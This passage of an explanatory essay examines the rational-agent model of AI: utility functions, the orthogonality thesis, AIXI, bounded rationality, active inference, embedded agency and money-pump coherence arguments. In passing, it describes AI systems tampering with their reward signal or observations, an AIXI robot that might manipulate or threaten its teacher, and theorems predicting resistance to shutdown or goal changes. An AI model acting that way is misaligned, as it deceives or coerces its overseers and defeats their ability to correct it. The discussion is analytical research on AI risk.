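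This works only if the prize is worth the same to the robot in either state. Suppose the prize is battery charge, which is worth twice as much to the robot when the door is locked and it has to go the long way round. If it believes there is a 0.3 chance that the door is locked, it will bet as if the chance were 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. Its bets can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so she can't tell from them that 0.46 is not the probability it believes.

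### What the utility function is about

Neither theorem determines what counts as an outcome. That choice can greatly change what the agent does, as Omohundro shows with a chess-playing robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its utility function is to make the number in this register as big as possible, the robot doesn't need to play chess, since a small subprogram can raise the number. Omohundro compares this to rats that pressed a button all day to stimulate their pleasure centres through implanted wires, instead of eating. If the utility function instead counts games won in the world, raising the number in the register doesn't increase the robot's utility.

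A utility function over observations has the same weakness. If the delivery robot values camera images of a parcel on the right desk, a photograph taped over the lens scores as highly as a delivery. Hibbard proves, for a small artificial example, that a utility function over the state of the world can avoid this. The example world has three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and scores a point each time it correctly guesses the third. It also has a switch that lets it replace its observations with anything it chooses. It never uses the switch, because it guesses right almost every time with real observations and only half the time with invented ones.

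The proof only works if the world is partly unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe the world, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. The designer also has to pick out the right variable. Hibbard imagines a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 when he isn't. To use it, the agent must identify both John Smith and his health in a world-model it learned for itself.

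The most general utility function scores whole histories of actions and observations, so it can take account of how a result came about. If a robot delivers a parcel on time by pushing past someone on the stairs, the function can give that history a lower score, even if the parcel, the desk and the person all end up as they would have otherwise. Hibbard points out that such a function can also express a moral code, by scoring each history on the number and seriousness of the rules the agent breaks.

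Utility functions over histories are so general that one can be found to fit any policy, including that of the robot that drives in circles. The independence axiom also constrains an agent's choices much less. As Hibbard notes, two different actions can never lead to the same history, because the history includes the action. The lotteries an agent actually chooses between therefore have no outcomes in common. So we can predict very little from the claim that an advanced AI will maximise utility until someone specifies what the utility is about.

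### Any goal, in principle

The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what the agent prefers. If we reverse the robot's numbers, so that losing the parcel scores 1 and a fast delivery scores 0, it still satisfies all four axioms and will plan just as carefully to lose parcels. A utility function can also describe someone who gives everything away to strangers.

Bostrom makes a similar claim about intelligent agents in general. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any" final goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about the number of paperclips in the universe. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and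 a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine a goal of one's choice. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human values.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defends a stronger form of the thesis, that pursuing a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. If an alien credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips. Their reasoning wouldn't depend on wanting money, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same methods.

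Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Once he has set these aside, he remarks that the classical picture of a rational agent already contains the thesis, since replacing a prescriptive utility function leaves the planning and prediction as they were. For agents without such a function, he offers other arguments:

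- Humans have had an enormous range of goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If we can build a human-level AI at all, we can probably build one with any goal that a human has had.
- People will pursue almost any aim with a gun to their head, and they are no less intelligent for it. An AI could contain both parties, with a simple monitoring routine that threatens the rest of the system unless it makes progress towards some goal.
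- Suppose someone builds an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with any goal could ask it about each of its options and pick the best, and together they would form a superintelligence with that goal.
- If all superintelligences came to share a few goals, this would have to happen even when their designers expected it and did everything they could to prevent it.

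The last two arguments apply to machines that humans might really build, but Armstrong accepts that they make the thesis about such machines more likely without proving it. The oracle argument also assumes that skill at prediction can be separated from the predictor's own goals, which some critics deny. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes two meanings of *orthogonality*: that almost all pairings of intelligence and motivation are possible, and that all pairings are about equally likely. Armstrong's arguments support only the first.

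That may be enough for a cautious risk argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis only to argue that a system's skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it cares about human welfare or dislikes power.

### Would a rational being choose better goals?

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that some preferences are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his present pains in the normal way, even on Tuesdays, but never about pain on a *future* Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) argues that this is irrational because the line he draws between days is arbitrary. But his preferences on Monday need not violate any axiom, since a utility function can give Tuesday's pain a weight of zero. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational in Parfit's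 sense and still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence in the orthogonality thesis.

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man's preference. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses her point that, if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves effectively work against each other. This change would make him a poor planner over the week, but a machine whose odd goal stayed the same would not have that problem.

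Moral facts might sway an agent more than the charge that its goals are arbitrary. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives three conditions for them to make every superintelligence moral. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. Even a moral superintelligence might endanger humans. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might have moral reasons to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

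Many specialists in metaethics lean towards these assumptions. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of them leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation. But Dung argues that internalism gives no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement and doesn't constrain what a superintelligence does. If a superintelligence declares that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

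Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal, but a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control. A chess computer that considers seizing the power supply is already reasoning about more than chess, and they see no reason why it would not also consider whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

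Häggström answers that an agent could question its goal, but would need a standard by which to judge it. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each goal leads to, and will usually keep the goal it has. It might switch if a more powerful AI promised it a huge number of paperclips for doing so. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, since he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. His answer works well for a maximiser with a fixed, built-in function, but less well for an agent like a human, whose goals are vague and partly in conflict, and who may have no settled standard.

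### Can intelligence be separated from goals?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, too many for any machine to score against a utility function. An intelligent system therefore needs to know what is relevant before it starts. Heylighen argues that organisms get this knowledge from values shaped by evolution, and that language models get it from human writing, which contains values as well as facts. On this view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

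The argument shows that a capable system needs guidance in its search, but the guidance doesn't have to be moral. A chess program avoids searching every line of play by learning which positions tend to win, which has nothing to do with kindness. A model that has learned how decent people write has also learned a lot about how villains write. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI systems on decisions drawn from science fiction, likewise treats its results as a challenge to orthogonality, because more general intelligence seems to come with common sense. Such results are evidence about the values that present training methods tend to produce, but they can't rule out that other methods would produce different ones.

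Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a true agent has only one final goal, its own existence. He says the only true agents we know are organisms, which maintain themselves, and he regards freely chosen goals as a human ideal. But this argument depends on reserving the word "agent" for self-maintaining systems. A machine that plans well towards some other goal could do just as much damage, whether or not we call it an agent.

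A more modest objection is that strange goals are possible, but some goals are more likely to last than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open will tend to outcompete the others. These agents may not be friendly to humans, but if the argument is right, a forecaster shouldn't treat all goals as equally likely.

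Dung finds some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, where the same methods can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function, including one that leads a system playing a video game to go round in circles collecting points. A trained system may not pursue the reward itself, so this is only indirect evidence about its goals. Dung also leaves open whether every reward function could produce competence across a wide range of real-world tasks. If only some can, broad competence would narrow the range of goals that a trained system is likely to have.

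## How the agent plans, and what limited computation changes

The delivery robot now has a probability that the door is locked and a utility for each way its trip can end. To choose an action it has to combine them, and the model's rule is to pick the policy with the highest expected utility. Levine states the rule for an agent that acts over many steps. Let τ be a complete course of events, from the first observation to the last action. Once the agent has settled on a policy π, its world-model gives each τ a probability, and the best policy is the one that maximises

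Σ P(τ | π) × u(τ)

where the sum runs over every possible τ. The agent compares whole policies, and not just first moves, because the value of a first move often depends on what the agent will do with what it learns.

Before the robot looks at the lights, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the door being locked. The short route has a 0.7 chance of a fast delivery, with utility 1, and a 0.3 chance of having to turn back, with utility 0.2. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The long route has utility 0.6 whether or not the door is locked.

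| What the robot has to go on | Probability of a locked door | Short route | Long route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its prior | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.6 | Short |
| A "locked" report | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.6 | Long |
| An "open" report | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.6 | Short |

The sensor will report "locked" with probability 0.41 and "open" with probability 0.59. If the robot plans to look first and then take the better route, it can expect 0.41 × 0.6 + 0.59 × 0.96, or about 0.81, which is about 0.05 more than it can expect from setting off at once. So the robot will look at the lights, although its utility function has no term for lights and nobody programmed it to be curious.

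Free information can't make a plan worse, since the robot could always ignore it, but it is useless if no report would change what the robot does. In mid-morning, when the caretaker rarely locks up, the prior might be 0.05. A "locked" report would raise that to 0.19, still well below the 0.5 at which this robot changes routes, so it has no reason to look. When getting information has a downside, such as a delay, the robot weighs that loss against the gain. Someone who knows for certain whether the door is locked could raise the value of the plan to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. Asking them is worthwhile if the delay lowers the plan's value by less than 0.12, or by less than 0.07 if the robot could use the sensor instead.

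### Planning over many steps

In a 2011 talk, Omohundro gave a general formula for an agent that receives sensations S₁, S₂ and so on, and takes actions A₁, A₂ and so on, for N steps. At step *t* it takes the action that maximises

Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N)

The sum runs over all the sensations the agent may still receive. The formula assumes that the agent will choose each later action by the same rule, given what it has seen by then. The formula has no separate step for updating beliefs, because it fixes past sensations at what the agent actually received. A hypothesis that made those sensations unlikely gives a low probability to every sequence that begins with them, so it has little influence on the choice.

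N is the agent's *horizon*, the number of steps it takes into account. Suppose the robot adds up the utilities of all its deliveries, and can give up 0.5 today to fit a camera that lets it see the door directly. The camera would raise the utility of each later delivery from 0.81 to 0.88, so fitting it increases the total only if the robot counts at least eight later deliveries.

If the agent's life has no fixed end, it can *discount*, giving later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite. If each delivery counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the camera's future benefits add up to about 0.61 and the robot fits it. If the factor is 0.8, they add up to 0.27 and it doesn't. So two agents that agree on how good each delivery is can disagree about whether to invest in the future. Without discounting, "immortality can cause laziness" (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial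 Intelligence*), because an agent that lives for ever can put off collecting its rewards indefinitely, since an infinite total is still infinite if it starts late.

### AIXI, the limiting case

Hutter's AIXI combines this kind of planning with Solomonoff's prior over programs. At step *k* AIXI takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. This goes on until step *m*, the end of AIXI's life. Its choice at step *k* is

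aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of a program *q* that is ℓ(q) bits long. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. |
| Σ(q) | Adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. |
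| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. |
| Σ(oₖrₖ), …, Σ(oₘrₘ) | Averages over what the environment might return at each step. |
| max(aₘ) and the other maxima | Assume that AIXI will make the best choice at each later step, given what it has seen by then. |
| arg max(aₖ) | Picks the action with the highest resulting score. |

Suppose only two programs are consistent with everything AIXI has seen: a ten-bit program in which the door is open and a twelve-bit program in which it is locked. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI acts as if the door were open with probability 0.8. If the rewards are the robot's utilities and only one trip is left, the short route has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 and the long route 0.6, so AIXI takes the short route. If it finds the door locked, it permanently eliminates the first program. AIXI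 learns only by eliminating programs, and it can handle chance events because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

AIXI pursues reward by definition, whereas a system trained by reward may not. Because the reward is part of what AIXI perceives, AIXI has the same weakness as a robot that values camera images of parcels. Hutter thought an AIXI robot would probably not tamper with its own reward system, because it would soon die and collect no more reward. That reasoning fails if the robot can find a way to survive. He also said the robot might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

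AIXI is still a theoretical ideal. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the theory built around it at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence that runs through human-level systems. It is harder to say in what sense AIXI is the best possible agent. Part of Hutter's argument is that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. But every policy passes this test, since for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what that policy does. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if its own prior generated the environment, but this does little more than restate AIXI's definition.

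The choice of prior also matters more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor with a poor prior will still see the evidence that corrects it, but an agent whose prior makes opening doors look fatal will never open one, so it won't learn that doing so is safe. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents AIXI as a theory "without adjustable parameters", but AIXI's prior depends on program lengths, which vary with the choice of universal machine.

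### Why no physical system plans this way

AIXI is incomputable because it uses Solomonoff's prior, and the way it chooses actions adds further difficulties. In 2012 Hutter described it as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody would know when it had. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that the standard version with an endless, discounted future is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that AIXI may have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, which can be impossible even when it can estimate each value to any desired precision. Another is that the standard definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. The agent becomes limit-computable if it accepts an action within a small margin of the best and uses a different definition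 of value.

Programmers have built much cruder approximations. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers a restricted class of environments and samples possible futures instead of going through them all. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

Exact planning would be impractical even with a computable prior. Omohundro called his formula "The Formula for Intelligence!" and noted on the same slide that it takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N computational steps, where S and A are now the numbers of possible sensations and actions. With ten of each and a horizon of N = 10, that is 10^21 computational steps. A machine that performs 10^18 of them a second would need about 17 minutes to choose one action. With a horizon of N = 20, it would need more than 400,000 times the age of the universe.

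If the agent can see the whole state of the world and knows the transition rule, it can take a shortcut by starting at the last step and working backwards, recording the best achievable value for each state. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, this takes only about 10,000 calculations. But *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out that nobody has an efficient exact method when part of the state is hidden or the rules are unknown. The best action then depends on the agent's history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Most of what robots and software agents do in the real world is this harder kind of problem.

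### Rationality with limited resources

Real systems can't plan exactly, but evolution still shapes organisms to survive and reproduce, and engineers still shape machines to do particular jobs. Omohundro uses this idea to model what he calls "rationally-shaped" minds. In his model, a fully rational designer considers every system that fits within some limit on memory and time, and picks the one whose actions have the highest expected utility for the designer. As the limit rises, the designer picks a different kind of system.

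| Type of system | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Always does the same thing | Moves left in a world with food on the left and electric shocks on the right |
| Stimulus-response | Responds directly to its present sensation | Heads for food at the centre of a grid when it can sense which side of the centre it is on |
| Simple learning | Estimates a few unknown quantities and acts on them | Tries two levers with unknown payoffs, then sticks to the one that seems better |
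| Deliberation | Builds models of the world and reasons about them | Works out which of several complicated worlds it is in, then plans for that one |
| Meta-reasoning | Manages its own thinking | Decides how long to plan, what to study and what to delegate |
| Self-improvement | Models and redesigns itself | Rewrites its own planning program |

The best policy for a single delivery needs only the second type. A simple circuit achieves the full 0.81 by sending the robot down the short route when the lights are on and the long route when they are off. The circuit is only an as-if maximiser because the designer has already done the planning. It will no longer be a good one if the caretaker starts leaving the lights on.

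More computation usually brings diminishing returns in Omohundro's model. A designer who has to supply the resources for it should stop adding computation once the next unit would use resources worth more than its benefit. In a simple environment that point comes early, so a small-brained insect can be a better use of resources than a large-brained mammal.

Limits on computation can also change how an agent behaves, not just make it perform worse. According to a talk abstract on the website of Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, such limits can make cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Perfect reasoners who know the number of rounds will betray each other in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first. A player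 too simple to count the rounds can't start this chain of reasoning.

Omohundro's designer is solving a version of *bounded optimality*, the problem of finding the best program that a given machine can run, as opposed to the best action. A program that makes the robot spend seven minutes working out how to save six minutes is a bad program, even if it gets the answer right.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can never fully account for the resources it spends on deliberating. If it maximised U(π) − C(π) instead of the utility U(π) of its policy, where C(π) is a penalty for the computation used to evaluate that policy, it would face another exact optimisation, typically harder than the first. That optimisation would also take computation, which the agent would have to account for in turn. The agent can still manage its time sensibly, but at some point it has to stop optimising and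 rely on a rule that it has not itself optimised, or run out of time.

### Good enough choices

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for settling on an option that is good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to current AI agents, which have to choose how much computation, money and human attention to use for each decision.

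Ortega and colleagues put satisficing into mathematical form. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option *x* without thinking, and P(x) the probability that it chooses *x* after deliberating. The agent picks P to maximise

Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation moves the agent from its starting habits, and α determines how heavily that shift is penalized. The solution is to choose each option x with probability proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

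Suppose the robot has no sensor and starts equally likely to take either route. The short route is worth 0.76 and the other 0.6. If α is 0, the robot doesn't deliberate and takes each route half the time. If α is 10, it takes the short route about 83% of the time, and if α is 50, it almost always does. As α grows, the robot's behaviour approaches that of an exact maximiser.

An agent can follow this rule without examining every option. It draws one at random according to Q and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws another. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million policies to choose from, whose utilities ranged from 0 to 1. By their formulas, an agent with an α of 50 would inspect only about a hundred policies on average and get a utility of about 0.98. Doubling the number of policies would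 not increase the average number of draws if the mix of good and bad ones stayed the same.

The method assumes that a single number, α, can represent every limit on an agent's thinking, but a machine that is short of time will make different mistakes from one that is short of memory. The formula also makes an agent's limits hard to tell apart from its preferences, because the agent's choices depend only on α multiplied by U. A robot that takes the short route 83% of the time may care a certain amount about speed, or it may care half as much and deliberate better, with an α twice as large.

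### Goals as predictions

Ortega and colleagues' agent maximises a quantity they call *free energy*, after a similar quantity in physics. A related quantity is central to *active inference*, an account of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience that Levine presents as an alternative to the utility-maximising view. Active inference replaces both exact updating and exact planning with methods that need less computation.

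For beliefs, the agent limits itself to a manageable family of probability distributions and looks for the member closest to the exact posterior. With 300 doors, it might treat the doors as independent and store 300 probabilities, instead of one for every combination. It scores each candidate *q* after an observation *x* by

F(q) = KL(q, exact posterior) − log P(x)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution approximates another and is zero only if they are the same. Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the one with the lowest F is the best approximation. The agent can calculate F without knowing either the exact posterior or P(x), so it avoids the enormous sum in Bayes' theorem.

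For goals, the agent has a second probability distribution, *g*, over the observations it would like to make. It gives each policy a score, and lower scores are better:

Σ (expected value of −log g(x)) − Σ (information that x gives about the hidden state)

with both sums running over the steps of the plan. The quantity −log g(x) is the "surprise" of an observation measured against the goal. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

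Any bounded utility function over observations can take this form. If we make *g* proportional to e^u, the robot's four utilities become probabilities of about 40% for a fast delivery, 27% for a ten-minute one, 18% for a fourteen-minute one and 15% for none. These probabilities represent preferences, not forecasts. A robot that only minimises surprise relative to them makes the same choices as one that maximises expected utility, so it shares the weakness of any agent that values observations.

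The two views differ in the second sum. An expected-utility maximiser values information only if it might lead to a better choice. The active predictor values it directly, one step ahead, so that it doesn't have to work out what it would do with every possible report. Measured with natural logarithms, a look at the sensor gives the robot about 0.23 units of information about the door. In mid-morning, when no report could change the robot's route, a look still gives 0.05 units, but the maximiser would assign the look no value. The active predictor saves computation on planning but will sometimes look at things that don't matter.

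This also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Multiplying them all by ten changes nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but here it concentrates 98% of *g* on fast deliveries, so the robot gives speed much more weight relative to information.

Critics of active inference have objected that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. That would follow if the agent measured surprise against its forecasts. The standard reply is that it measures surprise against its goals, so a dark room may be very surprising, and that it also seeks information, which the room doesn't provide.

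### An agent inside its own world

All these models place the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent *dualistic* and compare it to someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller, nothing in the game can alter the player's brain, and a clever enough player could hold the whole game in mind. A real robot is *embedded*, meaning that it is part of its environment. It is far smaller than the world it has to model, and water leaking onto its processor can change how it reasons.

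Even the instruction to pick the best action becomes unclear for an embedded agent. To compare two actions, the agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But an agent that understands its own program may be able to predict which one it will take. It then gives the other action a probability of zero, and calculating what would follow from that action means dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go wrong with a program that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* larger than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

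1. Suppose a proof of P exists and the program searches long enough to find it. It then takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is now true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program's own proof system can establish this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any statement for which a proof system can establish this is provable in that system. A proof of P therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

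The program makes no logical errors, but it still goes wrong because the "if" of logic doesn't capture what we mean when we ask what would happen if we did something else. The example shows that the maximisation rule is incomplete until someone specifies how the agent should evaluate actions it will not take. It doesn't predict that real systems will pass up money, because few of them choose by searching for proofs about themselves.

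Copies of the agent raise a similar problem. Suppose two copies of one program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If each treats the other's choice as fixed, both will betray, because betrayal gives each a better result whatever the other does. If each instead treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, both will cooperate and end up better off. Both ways of reasoning maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that reason in the second way. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can learn that similar agents tend to behave similarly.

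Another difficulty is that the environment can be larger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) represents the agent as a machine simulated by the environment, which guarantees that the environment has more capacity than the agent. Such an agent can't store a complete and accurate hypothesis about its world. Solomonoff's bound on prediction losses still holds, because it is relative only to the hypotheses the agent does have. But if none of those hypotheses is true, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the known guarantees about AIXI's actions no longer apply.

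An exact Bayesian also knows everything that follows from its beliefs, whereas a person can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move. Logical induction, one approach to this problem, treats mathematical statements like shares whose prices change as proofs are found. Levine explains that the prices are acceptable if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

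Attempts to put AIXI inside its environment have had partial success. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct attempt, in which AIXI uses a single Solomonoff prior to predict both its own actions and what the environment returns. They prove that when the environment just repeats each action back to the agent, there are some sequences of actions for which the agent never reliably learns this. However, the agent might never choose such a sequence, and with a standard correction to the prior it can learn any deterministic environment.

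Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that uses *reflective oracles*. To illustrate the problem these oracles address, Demski and Garrabrant describe a map of a road that is still unfinished. The builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no definite map can be right. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. It answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. AIXI-like agents can use it to model themselves and each other, and Meulemans and colleagues use it for the most general version of their theory. This approach solves the problem of self-reference but not the problem of size, because the agents still need unlimited computing power.

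The assumption that an agent stands outside its world matters most for predicting what it would let others do to it. Omohundro's slides list theorems that rational systems will resist being shut down or having their utility function changed, and the first assumption behind them is "mind external to environment". But an off switch is a part of the environment that acts on the mind. A dualistic model can represent shutdown as a state in which the agent's actions stop having any effect, and an agent planning with this model may well avoid that state. Changes to the agent's reasoning are harder to represent. AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, assumes its own policy is fixed whatever happens in the environment, so it would have no reason to stop someone from rewriting its program.

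## Why real systems might or might not fit the model

No physical machine can plan as AIXI does, so anyone who bases a forecast on the rational-agent model needs a reason to think real systems will come close to it. The best-known reason is that an agent that departs from the model will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return. If highly capable systems avoid such losses, they must behave as the model predicts.

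### The argument from exploitation

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The simplest kind relies on circular preferences. Suppose an agent starts with A. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap any item for one it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 cent |
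| 2 | C | B | 2 cents |
| 3 | B | A | 3 cents |

The agent now has A again and is three cents poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out.

Preferences like these can arise for understandable reasons. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. To keep their sugar intake down, they prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer three to one.

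An agent can also lose resources with no trader involved. Omohundro imagines someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person will drive round in circles, using up time and fuel. He calls anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting the agent a *vulnerability*. Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that an AI with a complicated history must obey a list of axioms, so he tried to derive the expected utility theorem from the resources an agent would lose by breaking them.

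Inconsistent beliefs can also cost an agent money. If an agent gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for one that pays a dollar if it lands tails. It loses 30 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) extends the argument to trade-offs between different goods. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy would have done strictly better. He argues that if Alice could not have rearranged her trades to get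 more of some fruit and no less of any other, we can describe her as putting a consistent relative value on each fruit. He presents this as one of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility.

Applied to AI, the argument has two premises. The first is that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes follow dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI won't follow such strategies. If both are true, sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

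### Pressures towards coherence

The second premise depends on something removing vulnerabilities from real systems. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro points to competitors and natural selection. A rival who discovers an agent's irrational preferences has an incentive to take money from it, and when one species exploits another's irrational behaviour, selection acts against that behaviour.

Both pressures act only on weaknesses that something exposes. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. They hadn't, so evolution didn't remove the flaw. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove even weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, as long as this doesn't take too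 many resources.

Designers also have reasons to want consistency. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) discusses Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The control system has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of firing. If it did this inconsistently, it would waste interceptors on some rockets and let more dangerous ones through.

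If inconsistent choices lower a system's score, training by reward will also tend to change the behaviour that produced them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, groups the pressures on future systems into human engineering, selection of the more capable systems, and the use of AI to improve AI. He thinks these pressures will probably make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but doubts that systems will become completely unexploitable as a result.

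### Agents that look ahead

The three-trade pump fails against an agent that knows all the offers in advance, because the agent can reason backwards from the last one. If it accepted the second trade, it would also accept the third and end up with A, three cents poorer. It would rather have C and be one cent poorer, so it stops after the first trade. It has paid a cent for something it prefers to A, which is not a loss by its own preferences.

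Gustafsson gives a different series of offers that defeats this foresight. The agent again starts with A. It can first pay a cent to keep A and end the trading. If it refuses, it can swap A for B and stop. If it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At the third offer, it would take C, which it prefers to A.
2. At the second offer, refusing would therefore lead to C. It prefers B to C, so it would take B.
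3. At the first offer, refusing would therefore lead to B. It prefers A to B, even with a cent less, so it pays.

The agent could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. It can't rely on itself to do so because it would prefer C at the third offer. In a longer version of this money pump, the agent pays over a million dollars.

An agent with circular preferences can escape exploitation only by acting against one of them or by changing them, so there is good reason to expect fewer such preferences in systems that often face exploitation. But an agent without circular preferences can still lack a utility function.

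### What the theorems assume

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem supports the argument's first premise. Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI risk usually cite and found that none proves the premise.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and of Savage | Agents that satisfy the axioms rank options by expected utility | Any claim that violating the axioms leads to losses |
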